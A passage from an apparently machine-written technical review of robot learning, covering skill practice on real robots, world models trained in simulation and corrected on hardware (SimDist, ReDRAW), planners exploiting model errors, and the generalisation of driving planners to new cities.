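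Kumar and colleagues then tested EES on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In one task, the robot had to leave a ball on a slanted table. The ball rolls off if placed there directly, so the robot had to put a ring on the rougher part of the table and place the ball inside it. The other task was to clear toys into a bin. The researchers did five independent learning runs for each task, with three test trials at each stage.

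| Skills executed in practice | Ball and ring | Clearing toys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| 120 | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| 240 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Each run took one to three hours. These results are good evidence that a robot can improve by practising on real objects. Only EES ran on Spot, so they don't show that it chooses skills better than other methods on a real robot. MIT EECS's *Helping robots practice skills independently to adapt to unfamiliar environments* says that earlier methods would probably have needed more than 10 hours per task, but the robot trials did not test this.

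Kumar and colleagues also supplied the symbolic descriptions of the skills and chose the features for the important classifiers. They used low tables so that the robot could see the objects, gave the brush a 3D-printed grip and put wheels under some of the furniture. Using the robot in an ordinary home would require repeating some of this work.

Unlike the 2023 samplers, EES assumes that a skill's chance of success does not depend on how the robot carried out earlier steps. In the L-shaped container, it would record putting the short block in the long arm as a success, even though this leaves no room for the long block. Kumar and colleagues suggest also learning to predict whether a whole plan is feasible. Li (2026), in *Joint Active Learning of Feasibility Classifiers and Skill Policies*, combines both kinds of learning in a system called BALLeR, so far only in simulation.

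### Practice on a limited budget

EES looks only one round of practice ahead. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this leads to the wrong choice. A robot has three skills, each of which works 10% of the time and gains 10 percentage points per practice episode. The first skill alone earns a reward of 1, while the second and third together earn 4.

One episode of practice on the first skill raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.2. One episode on either of the two skills in the harder plan raises that plan's expected reward only to 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08. A robot that looks one step ahead therefore always practises the first skill and ends with a reward of 1. With 20 episodes, it could have practised each of the other two skills nine times and earned 4.

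Their method plans the whole practice budget at once. It predicts how each skill will improve with practice, then chooses the allocation with the highest expected reward. With 30 practice episodes, a real robot learned to start a toaster, for a reward of 1. With 60, it learned to open and close a microwave and made oatmeal, for a reward of 2. In a simulated chore with plans of up to 10 skills, even random practice beat EES, because no single round of practice appeared to help and EES had no rule for exploring in that situation. The allocation is optimal only if the predictions are right, and an overconfident prediction can commit the robot to a plan it has no time to learn.

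*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) applies a similar idea to general-purpose robot models. The method chooses tasks that are possible in the current scene but the robot has not mastered. In human assessments of eight real tasks, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%.

All of these methods count attempts or tasks, but some attempts take far more time or human help than others. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) measured both with a small home-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and back, so that each task reset the other. The arm spent about a quarter of its 51 minutes of robot time returning to its starting pose and waiting for the success detector. A person had to help 11 times, partly because cubes ended up out of reach. EES assumes that a robot can always get back to a state where it can practise, which was not true even in this simple setup.

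Repeated practice also changed the situations the arm faced. Its policy for placing the cube succeeded in 10 of 10 trials from positions set by hand, but in only 28 of 47 attempts during continuous practice. In an earlier version, the arm started each attempt wherever the last one had ended, and it failed all five times. The demonstrations had all started from the same pose. Telrandhe and Sharma kept the policies fixed, so their figures show the drop in success during practice but not what the robot could have gained from it.

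Exploration in a home can also annoy people or cause damage. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) reduces this risk by starting the planner with constraints that ensure safe and competent behaviour, then learning a user's preferences only as additional constraints. For example, a feeding robot learned over five meals, four of them simulated, to move a plate that would otherwise have blocked the user's view. Only adding constraints prevents the robot from learning to ignore a safety rule, though it also rules out learning a grasp that the original planner did not allow.

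### Dependence on a simulator

Mendez-Mendez and colleagues did not test their planner on a physical robot. The planner checks every proposal in a faithful simulator, so the distribution shift in their experiments comes from new objects and chores, not from errors in physics or sensing. In a real kitchen, a grasp that worked in the simulator might slip, and the robot would then store the failed grasp as a good example unless it also checked the real result.

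The planner also replays all its past data, which would become impractical over a long deployment. A smaller sample could replace the full record, but the study did not test how much this would reduce performance. The number of proposals is also an imperfect measure of planning time, because a diffusion model runs its network many times for each proposal. If simulation is fast, a sampler that needs fewer proposals may still take longer.

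Learning a sampler is no longer the obvious choice when a simulator is available. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to write complete planning programs. Each agent received a description of the task and access to a simulator, but no hand-written skills or samplers. The agents could run experiments before submitting a program, which had to solve 100 unseen problems without further help from a language model.

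In the 16 environments that had a hand-engineered planner, that planner solved 47% of the problems on average. Programs written by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56%, those by Claude Code with Opus 5 solved 82%, and those by Codex with GPT-6 Astra solved 95%. The agents still did badly on some tasks with many small objects, such as one sweeping environment where GPT-6 Astra's programs succeeded in only 3% of trials.

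These agents can guess that an object needs a side grasp and write a test to check, which gives them an advantage over a sampler that can only try variations on its past successes. Merler and colleagues found that the agents used such targeted experiments to work out the simulated physics and check unusual cases. However, the agents' programs were fixed before testing, and the test problems came from the same distribution as the practice problems, with every object's position known exactly. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the programs would work in a different house or with an inaccurate simulator.

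Kumar and colleagues suggest that even a rough simulator could speed up a real robot's practice and help it avoid actions it cannot undo. But nobody has exact models of all the objects in a home before the robot arrives, so the robot would have to learn parts of the simulation during deployment.

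## A planner that corrects its simulated world model on the real robot

A hand-written simulator is hard to correct from a robot's camera images because somebody has to work out which of its equations is wrong. A world model is a neural network, so ordinary training can adjust it to match what the robot observes. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimDist, a method that trains a world model on simulated data and plans with it on a real robot. SimDist then uses recordings of the robot's runs to retrain only the part of the model that predicts the effects of actions.

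### The parts of the world model

SimDist uses an *encoder* to compress each observation into a *latent state*, a list of 64 numbers that describes the scene. The model makes its predictions in this form instead of predicting future camera images.

| Part | What it computes | Retrained on the real robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The latent state for the current observation | No |
| History encoder | A summary of recent observations and actions | No |
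| Latent dynamics | The latent states that would follow from a candidate sequence of actions | Yes |
| Reward model | The reward at each step of that predicted future | No |
| Value model | The reward still to come after each predicted state | No |
| Base policy | A suggested sequence of actions | No |

The dynamics network predicts all the future states of a plan in one pass, instead of feeding each prediction back in to get the next. A graphics processor can therefore evaluate many plans at once, and a laptop can replan for a walking robot 50 times a second.

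### Choosing an action

The planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which works by sampling:

1. The program collects hundreds of candidate action sequences. Some are random and others are noisy copies of the base policy's suggestion.
2. The dynamics model predicts the latent states that each sequence would produce.
3. The reward and value models score each predicted future.
4. The program averages the best sequences, giving more weight to higher scores, and samples new candidates around the average. It does this three times per decision on a robot arm and eight times on a four-legged robot.
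5. The robot executes the first action, takes a new observation and plans again.

With r for predicted reward, V for predicted value, T for the number of steps in the plan and γ for the discount factor, the score is

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_(T−1) + γᵀV(z_T),

where z_T is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan.

In MPPI, a candidate's weight grows exponentially with its score. Suppose three candidates begin by moving a peg 4, 8 and 0 millimetres to the left and score 3, 2 and 0. If the weights are proportional to e raised to the score, the candidates get about 71%, 26% and 3.5% of the total weight, and the robot moves the peg by the weighted average, 4.9 millimetres to the left.

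The planner looks one second ahead for the arm (five steps at five steps per second) and half a second ahead for the four-legged robot. The value model has to account for everything later, such as whether the peg is in a good position for insertion. The simulation lemma described earlier gives a reason to prefer short plans, since prediction errors have less time to compound, but short plans also make the planner depend heavily on its value model.

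### Why search finds a model's errors

A planner that compares many plans tends to pick one that its model scores too highly. Suppose 250 plans are equally good and the model's score for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average, even though the model has no overall bias. With 1,000 plans, the figure rises to about 3.2. A planner like MPPI then samples its next candidates near the highest-scoring plans, so it can move further into a region where the model is wrong.

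Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in simulation. In one task, an agent had to get through a door in a wall. Its planner used a world model called DINO-WM and the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 plans per round, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and samples the next 300 around them. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

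They also compared predicted and true costs among the candidates. At round 10, about 85% of the predicted cost difference between two plans was real. At round 20, only 44% was real, so the planner was choosing plans mostly based on the model's errors.

An inconsistency in the training data had caused much of the problem. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The search found plans with oversized actions that exploited this mismatch. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82%.

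The effect varies a lot between systems. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, some of which used the MPPI planner. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of such problems.

Tian and colleagues reduced the damage without changing the world model. They trained a small network that takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the planned actions between them, then penalized plans that differed from the estimate. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76%, but did not significantly help the planners that rarely lost a solved problem.

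Another option is to restrict the planner's search. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to help an existing robot policy when a learned value indicates that the policy has stopped making progress. The planner starts from the policy's suggestion and varies it only in ways that are common in recorded action sequences. On a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 40% to 60%. Crosby and colleagues report that the restriction reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it. The restriction also makes the planner unlikely to find manoeuvres that differ greatly from the recordings.

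SimDist replans after every action, so the robot follows a bad plan only briefly. It also runs far fewer rounds of search than Tian and colleagues did. But its main defence is training the world model on bad plans as well as good ones.

### Simulated mistakes and recoveries

Most of the plans MPPI considers are worse than anything an expert would do. A world model trained only on expert runs has no examples of a dropped peg or a stumble, so it may predict far too good an outcome for a clumsy plan. Levy and colleagues therefore added mistakes to the simulated data.

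They first train an expert by reinforcement learning in the simulator, where it can access the exact state of every object. They save several unfinished versions of the expert during training, as well as its value function, which estimates the reward the expert would collect from any given state. To generate the data, they run a mixture of the finished and unfinished experts and add bursts of random noise to the actions. On the arm, each burst lasts one to five steps, with five to ten noise-free steps in between. The noise may knock the robot off course, so the data also includes its attempts to recover during the noise-free steps.

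The simulator labels every step with its reward and the expert's value for that state. The world model learns its dynamics, rewards and values from all the data, but the base policy learns only from clean expert actions. The model therefore learns the consequences of mistakes without the policy learning to imitate them.

Each arm task has 100,000 simulated trajectories, in which about 36% of the actions are optimal. The four-legged robot's walking dataset has about 100 million steps, of which 56% are clean expert actions. Generating this dataset took about 7 hours on one graphics processor, and training the world model took another 28 hours.

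Levy and colleagues trained several altered versions of the model and tested them in simulation. The arm columns show success rates, and the walking column shows average reward per run.

| | Peg insertion | Table leg | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.90 | 0.85 | 22.78 |
| Half the data | 0.72 | 0.61 | 22.73 |
| A tenth of the data | 0.06 | 0.02 | 19.38 |
| Expert data only, same amount | 0.10 | 0.05 | 16.68 |
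| Rewards and values judged one step at a time | 0.82 | 0.60 | 19.47 |
| Latent state also trained to reconstruct observations | 0.32 | 0.21 | 23.34 |

Replacing the mixture with expert runs harmed peg insertion almost as much as removing 90% of the data, and harmed walking even more than that removal did. The whole world model was trained on the altered data each time, so the results do not show which part most needed examples of mistakes. The model's predictions of dynamics, rewards and values could each have been wrong for a bad plan.

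The last row shows the effect of training the world model to reconstruct its observations, which many world models are trained to do. Reconstruction forces the latent state to preserve visual details whether or not they matter to the task. It helped slightly in walking, where the robot observes the ground through a simple height map, but greatly reduced success on the arm, which has three cameras.

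### Correcting the dynamics

Adaptation on the real robot repeats a short loop:

1. The robot attempts the task, planning with the current world model.
2. The program stores the observations and actions from every attempt, including failures.
3. It freezes the encoders, reward model, value model and base policy.
4. It trains the dynamics model on all the real data collected so far, to reduce its prediction error.
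5. The robot plans with the corrected dynamics and collects more data.

On the arm, step 4 takes place after every 20 attempts. Let E(o) be the frozen encoder's latent state for an observation o, and let ẑ be the dynamics model's prediction for the same moment. The loss for a plan that starts at time t is

loss = Σ ‖ẑ_(t+i) − E(o_(t+i))‖²,

summed over the steps i of the prediction. If a latent state had only two numbers, and the model predicted (0.5, 0.2) where the encoder produced (0.8, 0.6), that step would add 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

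The loss contains no rewards, so nobody has to measure how well the robot is doing. The robot can also learn from failed attempts. When it drops a peg, it still records what its actions led to, whereas the household planner in the previous section learned nothing from a chore it could not finish.

The robot collects its data by following its own plans, which helps correct the errors a planner is most likely to exploit. If the model predicts firm footing on a slippery panel, the planner chooses a normal stride, the foot slips, and the slip becomes training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies the same principle to a different kind of planner, repeatedly fine-tuning the world model on corrected versions of the trajectories the planner proposes.

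Overly pessimistic predictions are harder to correct. If the model wrongly predicts that a wide, crouching stride will make the robot fall, the planner avoids that stride and never collects the data that would show the mistake. This is a mild form of the self-generated data feedback loop. Training on other strides may happen to fix the prediction, but the planner doesn't deliberately test it.

### What the frozen rewards and values must get right

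Levy and colleagues argue that the simulator and the real world share the overall structure of a task, even where their physics differ. For example, a peg near the hole is closer to success than one on the floor, whatever the friction. They say the value function only has to separate good states from bad ones, not predict real returns exactly, because the planner uses it to compare plans.

Suppose two plans end in states with real values of 10 and 6, and the frozen model estimates those values as 7 and 3. Both estimates are wrong by 3, but the planner makes the same choice as it would with the real values. MPPI also gives the two plans the same relative weights, since these depend only on the difference in score. If the estimates were 7 and 6, the planner would still favor the better plan, though less strongly, and it would choose the worse one only if the estimates reversed their order.

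The order can change because the value function also depends on physics. SimDist's value function estimates the reward the simulated expert would earn from a state under simulated dynamics. A state in which the robot leans into a fast stride may have a high value on a simulated floor with good grip but a low value on a slippery real floor. The corrected dynamics model can predict a fall within the next half second, but beyond that the planner relies on values learned under simulated physics.

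*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this kind of reversal mathematically. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real environment. It proves that when the set of possible policies is large enough, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank every policy correctly or rate them all the same. SimDist's world model therefore can't be expected to rank every policy correctly. The robot only needs the model to get the order mostly right among the plans it considers at any moment, and whether the model does so has to be tested by experiment.

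Levy and colleagues compared predicted values during a successful and a failed attempt to insert a real peg from the same starting position. The value rose steadily in the successful attempt and dropped sharply in the failed one when the robot let go of the peg. This is encouraging, but choosing between two plausible ways to push the peg into the hole requires finer distinctions than recognizing a dropped peg.

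### Tests on an arm and a quadruped

The arm had to insert a peg into a hole in one task and screw a leg into a small table in the other. Its starting conditions came from either a narrow area of 2 by 2 centimetres or a wide area of 35 by 35 centimetres. Each success rate covers 20 attempts.

The four-legged robot had to cross a slippery slope and a stretch of memory foam. The slope had two Teflon-coated panels, tilted at 3.0 and 5.7 degrees, and Levy and colleagues wrapped the robot's feet in smooth plastic to make them slip more. The simulator varied friction during training but did not model soft ground, so training did not cover the foam.

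Levy and colleagues put the amount of real data at 15–30 minutes, though the quadruped used 35.7 minutes on the slope and 32.1 on the foam. They report that SimDist typically scored about twice as high as any other method across all the tasks. The quadruped results below combine five attempts at each of three speeds. The slope course was 1.82 metres long and the foam course 3 metres.

| | Slope: completed | Slope: average distance | Foam: completed | Foam: average distance |
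|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model before real data | 0 of 15 | 0.68 m | 5 of 15 | 2.36 m |
| Cloned policy before real data | 3 of 15 | 1.18 m | 4 of 15 | 2.02 m |
| SimDist | 14 of 15 | 1.81 m | 15 of 15 | 3.00 m |
| IQL | 0 of 15 | 0.28 m | 6 of 15 | 1.97 m |
| RLPD | 0 of 15 | 0.34 m | – | – |

IQL and RLPD are reinforcement-learning methods designed to make good use of stored data. On foam, IQL covered about two-thirds of SimDist's distance, so SimDist did not go twice as far there. But distance understates the difference, because it was capped at the length of the course. SimDist completed 15 crossings on foam, while IQL completed 6.

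Before adaptation, the planner did worse on the slope than a simple policy that copied the simulated expert, probably because it was planning for grip that did not exist. The comparison is not exact because the policy used a different network, and on foam the unadapted planner went slightly further than the policy. Still, the slope result fits the evidence that planning with a wrong model can be worse than not planning.

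Levy and colleagues tested the corrected dynamics on a slope run that they had kept out of training. The average prediction loss, which is a squared distance, fell from 0.076 to 0.019, so the typical error halved. When the robot's front left foot slipped at one point in the run, the corrected model predicted the slip, while the original model predicted firm contact.

This is only one run, and Tian and colleagues' wall task shows that a model with a normal prediction error can still mislead a planner. The better evidence that the correction helped is that the same robot went from no completed slope crossings to 14. The arm's successes per minute also rose during adaptation, to about 1.5 to 2 times the starting rate.

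### Whether the other methods had the same information

On the slope, both reinforcement-learning methods ended up performing far worse than the cloned policy they started from. On foam, RLPD made the robot so unstable that Levy and colleagues did not evaluate it there. They attribute these failures to catastrophic forgetting, since a policy uses the same weights to represent the task and the robot's physics.

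The quadruped comparison was fairly even. All three methods used SimDist's reward model and the same amount of real data, and IQL also started with a value function trained in simulation. It is therefore unlikely that SimDist did better only because it had a better measure of success.

The arm comparison was less even, and each side had an advantage. SimDist used detailed reward and value models from the simulator, while IQL and RLPD learned from a reward that recorded only whether the task had succeeded. Levy and colleagues chose this success-only reward because detailed rewards are hard to measure on a real arm. But IQL and RLPD also received 20 human demonstrations, which the basic version of SimDist did not use. A second version of SimDist, which also fine-tuned the base policy on those demonstrations, did even better.

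SGFT, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, also transfers a value function from simulation, but it trains a policy on the robot instead of planning with a world model. It avoided the collapse but learned much more slowly than SimDist. Much of SimDist's stability therefore seems to come from keeping the simulator's value function, and much of its learning speed from planning with corrected dynamics.

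Levy and colleagues also trained two imitation methods on 100 real demonstrations, including versions that used SimDist's simulated data. SimDist's lead over the other methods grew when the starting area was wider. A simulator should help most in this case, because it can generate starting positions that 100 demonstrations don't cover.

### What happens when more of the model learns

Levy and colleagues repeated the real-world adaptation with more parts of the model free to change. Unfreezing the encoder caused a complete loss of performance through model drift. The encoder began to produce latent states unlike those the frozen reward and value models had been trained on, so those models' scores became meaningless.

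The loss function cannot prevent this. Suppose the latent state has two numbers, the peg's distance from the hole and its tilt, and the value model reads them in that order. If training makes both the encoder and the dynamics model swap the two numbers, the prediction loss stays the same, but the value model now treats the tilt as the distance. A real network's encoding would change in less tidy ways, but the effect is similar, and an engineer watching only the prediction loss would see nothing wrong. Freezing the encoder fixes the meaning of each number, so the dynamics model can reduce its loss only by predicting better.

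Unfreezing the value function caused it to lose what it had learned in simulation. Retraining it meant estimating, from half an hour of real experience, which early actions had led to success much later. These estimates overwrote the ones learned from millions of simulator steps. Levy and colleagues did not try unfreezing the reward model because they had no accurate real-world reward labels to train it on.

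The dynamics model is not frozen and trains only on real data during adaptation, so a robot that has adapted to Teflon may wrongly predict slips on carpet. The model's summary of recent observations and actions could help it tell the two surfaces apart, but the reported trials tested each robot only on the task it had adapted to. A cautious engineer would keep a copy of the original dynamics model or mix simulated data back into the training.

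Freezing the value function also limits improvement, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge. When several real plans lead to states with nearly the same high value, the planner has no basis for choosing the best one, however accurate its dynamics model is. They suggest that near-perfect success may require updating the value function selectively, but their experiment with unfreezing it shows why this is difficult on the robot.

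### Learning a correction instead of a new model

*Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents ReDRAW, a method that changes even less of the world model. It freezes the dynamics network along with everything else. A second, much smaller network learns a correction, or *residual*, to the dynamics network's predictions.

ReDRAW's latent state consists of 256 variables, each of which takes one of four values. The frozen dynamics network gives every possible value a number u, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The small network looks at the current latent state and action and outputs a correction e:

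corrected probabilities = softmax(u + e).

A simplified variable might have two values, "grips" and "slips". If the frozen network outputs 2 and 0 for them, the model predicts an 88% chance of gripping. Corrections of −1.5 and +1.5 change the outputs to 0.5 and 1.5, which lowers the chance of gripping to 27%. Corrections of zero would leave the simulator's prediction unchanged. The small network learns to make the corrected probabilities match the frozen encoder's encoding of what happened next. Like SimDist's, this training needs no real-world reward labels.

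SimDist uses its corrected model to search for a new plan at every step, whereas ReDRAW uses its corrected model to train a policy by reinforcement learning on imagined runs. With ReDRAW, only the encoder and policy run on the robot, so a correction to the dynamics does not change the robot's behaviour until the policy has trained with it.

However, this practice also gives ReDRAW new values that reflect the corrected physics, so it isn't limited by frozen values as SimDist is. ReDRAW learns these values from unlimited imagined experience instead of half an hour of real runs. The risk is that the policy learns to exploit any remaining errors in the model, as any optimiser can.

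Lanier and colleagues first tested ReDRAW on four simulated tasks whose physics they changed, for example by adding wind or reversing the effect of every action. For adaptation, they used 40,000 steps recorded by an expert under the new physics. Ordinary fine-tuning improved performance in some cases but always overfitted eventually. ReDRAW reached high scores and kept them through 3 million updates, which took one to three days. This stability matters on a real robot because testing after every few updates to find the best time to stop is often impractical.

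The new network's small size does not fully explain this stability. Lanier and colleagues also trained equally small networks to replace the frozen predictions instead of adding to them, including some that took those predictions as an input. All of them did worse than the correction. They conclude that adding to the simulator's predictions limits how far training can depart from them.

Lanier and colleagues then used ReDRAW on a small wheeled robot that uses a camera to follow a lane. The simulator was a 3D reconstruction of the real track, and the real data were 17 minutes of human driving, which included some random but safe actions. Without correction, the policy could complete laps but strayed far from the centre of the lane, whereas the corrected policy stayed close to it. In a harder version, they reversed the robot's controls, and ReDRAW was the only method tested that could still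 complete a lap.

Like SimDist, ReDRAW depended on broad simulated experience. It worked best with data from an exploring agent that sought out states where the world model was uncertain. When the data came from a policy trained only on the original task, the model sometimes didn't cover the movements needed under the new physics.

SimDist improved steadily, but Lanier and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline overfitted, even though it froze the encoder and retrained the dynamics much as SimDist does. One difference is that SimDist's planner kept adding new runs to the data, including runs in which its latest plans had gone wrong, while the baseline trained repeatedly on one fixed set of expert recordings. The baseline also retrained its policy inside the fine-tuned model, where the policy could learn to exploit the model's errors in situations far from those recorded. Levy and colleagues did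 not include ReDRAW in their comparisons, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

When the robot leaves the slippery floor, switching off the small correction network restores the original dynamics exactly, and an engineer could store a separate correction for each surface. But Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that a small network can express only fairly simple changes from limited data. Reversing the controls is a large change but a simple one, because the same rule applies everywhere. Foam that sinks by a different amount under each foot may be harder to capture, and SimDist's larger dynamics model has more capacity to learn it.

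## Driving planners moved to new cities and conditions

ReDRAW steered a small car around a track with no other traffic. On a public road, a planner must also handle drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, whose behaviour is much harder to simulate than a shelf or a slippery floor. Developers therefore train driving planners on recordings of real traffic and build simulators from similar recordings.

### Simulators built from recorded traffic

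Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe how one such simulator, nuPlan, turns 1,300 hours of real driving into 15-second tests:

1. The program loads the road map and the position, heading and speed of every road user at one moment in a recording.
2. The planner receives this information and returns a path for the next eight seconds.
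3. A controller converts the start of the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple model of a car computes where the vehicle goes.
4. The other road users move, and the planner plans again from the new situation.

The planner gets exact positions and an accurate map, so these tests leave out sensor errors.

In step 4, the other road users can repeat what they did in the recording. Their behaviour is then human, but they cannot react to the tested car. If it brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, cites earlier work in which such collisions caused most of the interventions in simulation.

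The alternative is to control the other vehicles with a rule. nuPlan uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed v and its distance s to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the target speed, s* the desired gap and δ a constant. For example, a car might be travelling at 10 metres per second with a target speed of 15, a desired gap of 10 metres, a = 1 and δ = 4. It accelerates at about 0.55 metres per second squared if it has 20 metres of free road ahead, but brakes gently, at about 0.2, if it has only 10.

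The IDM formula has no term for vehicles to the side, so an IDM car at a junction keeps to the centre of its lane and may cut across a car that a human driver would let through. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the most relevant IDM vehicles with ones controlled by a diffusion model trained to behave like real traffic. In a set of difficult scenarios, the recorded paths of human drivers scored 68.8 out of 100 among IDM vehicles and 85.9 after the replacement.

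The change also altered the planners' ranking. The rule-based PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while the learned Diffusion Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7. However, a learned planner may have an advantage among learned road users, just as a planner based on IDM may have one among IDM cars. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) raises the concern about IDM-based planners in nuPlan.

### Matching a recorded path and driving the car

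*Open-loop* scoring measures the distance between the path a planner proposes at each moment of a recording and the path the human driver took. The planner never controls the car. In *closed-loop* scoring, the planner drives, so its decisions affect the situations it faces next. nuPlan's closed-loop score combines progress, comfort, speed and the time left before a possible collision. An at-fault crash, a serious departure from the road or a failure to make progress usually reduces the scenario's score to zero.

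Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that planners with good open-loop scores tended to drive badly. The table shows results on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The closed-loop tests used replayed traffic.

| | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 |
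| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with learned corrections | 84 | 93 |

PDM-Open, the best planner in open-loop tests, receives the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, but no information about other road users. It can match a human's path because a car mostly continues its current motion over the next few seconds. When the planner controls the car, its small errors add up and the car eventually leaves the road.

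PDM-Closed simulates 15 variations of the IDM rule, combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, and follows the one with the best score. PDM-Hybrid adds learned corrections only to the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. These corrections doubled the open-loop score but didn't change how the car drove, because the controller uses only the first two seconds of the path.

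By 2026 two learned planners, PLUTO and CaRL, had narrowly overtaken PDM-Closed on Val14 with replayed traffic. However, Val14 comes from the same cities as the training data. Tests in CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns, often have a similar limitation. According to *Fail2Drive* (2026), CARLA benchmarks reuse objects, road users and scenario types from training, so a high score may reflect memorization.

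### Five planners in unfamiliar cities

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners trained on nuPlan's North American and Singaporean data, without further training, in 1,182 scenarios from five new cities: Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. The new scenarios contain many more pedestrians and cyclists, as well as car parks and unfamiliar junctions.

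The recordings come from drones, which capture road users that a car's sensors would miss, such as those behind a lorry. A simulator built from a car's recordings leaves those hidden spaces empty, so a planner can turn into them without encountering anyone. Canevaro and colleagues cut the drone recordings into 18-second episodes and picked a moving car in each for the planner to control. They discarded episodes in which the original human path failed the simulator's checks, and inspected the rest by hand.

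The tests covered one rule-based planner and four learned ones. PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner learned by imitating human drivers, and PLUTO also refines its paths with rules. The fourth learned planner, from *CaRL* (2025), learned by trial and error in simulation, with simple rewards. The last two columns below refer to the new cities with replayed traffic. "Kept moving" means the car made at least 20% of the human driver's progress.

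| | Val14, replayed | New cities, replayed | New cities, IDM traffic | Kept moving | No at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 66.7% | 89.3% |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 52.4% | 86.0% |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.0 | 52.7% | 89.0% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.4 | 63.3% | 78.9% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 91.4% | 89.3% |
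| Recorded human path | 96.4 | 90.7 | 71.6 | 99.8% | 100% |

The new scores would have been lower under nuPlan's usual rules. Canevaro and colleagues allowed a car to stray 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3, and halved the minimum time to collision from 1 second to 0.5. They relaxed these limits because the original ones cut the human drivers' score from about 90 to 65 in scenarios where nothing dangerous had happened. Because of this change, the drop in score from Val14 to the new cities is only a rough measure of lost performance.

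The learned planners failed mostly by getting stuck. PlanTF and PLUTO made less than a fifth of the human's progress in nearly half of the scenarios. Diffusion Planner sometimes stopped on an empty road. Most planners waited behind parked vehicles they could have passed using the opposite lane.

### How gracefully the reinforcement-learning planner degrades

With replayed traffic, CaRL scored 24.5 points more than PDM-Closed, the next best planner. Much of that lead comes from one town, Sindelfingen, which has 490 of the 1,182 scenarios. CaRL scored 73.5 there and PDM-Closed scored 27.2. In the other four cities combined, CaRL led by about 9 points, and in Munich the two were almost level, at 57.6 and 57.0. With IDM traffic, CaRL led PLUTO, its closest rival, by 7 points overall and by about 4 outside Sindelfingen.

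CaRL made more progress than PDM-Closed, but the collision figures don't support Canevaro and colleagues' conclusion that it was also safer. The two planners avoided at-fault collisions equally often with replayed traffic. With IDM traffic, CaRL had at-fault collisions in 15.6% of scenarios and PDM-Closed in 9.9%. A car that travels less far has fewer chances to hit anything, and CaRL covered 84% of the human driver's progress, compared with 53% for PDM-Closed. Relative to progress, their collision rates were therefore about the same.

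CaRL was also the only reinforcement-learning planner in the test, so these results are stronger evidence about CaRL than about reinforcement learning in general. Canevaro and colleagues suggest three reasons for its success: exploration led it into bad situations it had to recover from, it trained with both replayed and reactive traffic, and its rewards closely matched what the benchmark measures. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these effects.

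The rewards alone probably do not explain the result. PDM-Closed also chooses its paths with a scoring function close to nuPlan's, yet its score almost halved. However, it can only consider paths within a metre of the lane's centre, so it may have had no good way past a parked lorry. A fairer test would be to train an imitation planner and a reinforcement-learning planner in closed loop with the same network, then grade them on a metric that neither was trained to maximise.

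### Noise that adds up

The other half of the benchmark disturbs the car instead of moving it to a new city. At every step, the program adds random errors to the planner's acceleration and steering commands, so the car does not quite do what the planner asked. In one version, each error is independent of the last. In the other, the errors follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each error starts from the previous one:

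new error = old error − 2 · (old error) · Δt + σ √Δt · ε.

Here Δt is the time step, σ sets the strength of the noise and ε is a new random number at each step, with a standard deviation of 1. The middle term pulls the error back towards zero, typically over about half a second. Like a gust of crosswind, the error pushes the car the same way for several steps.

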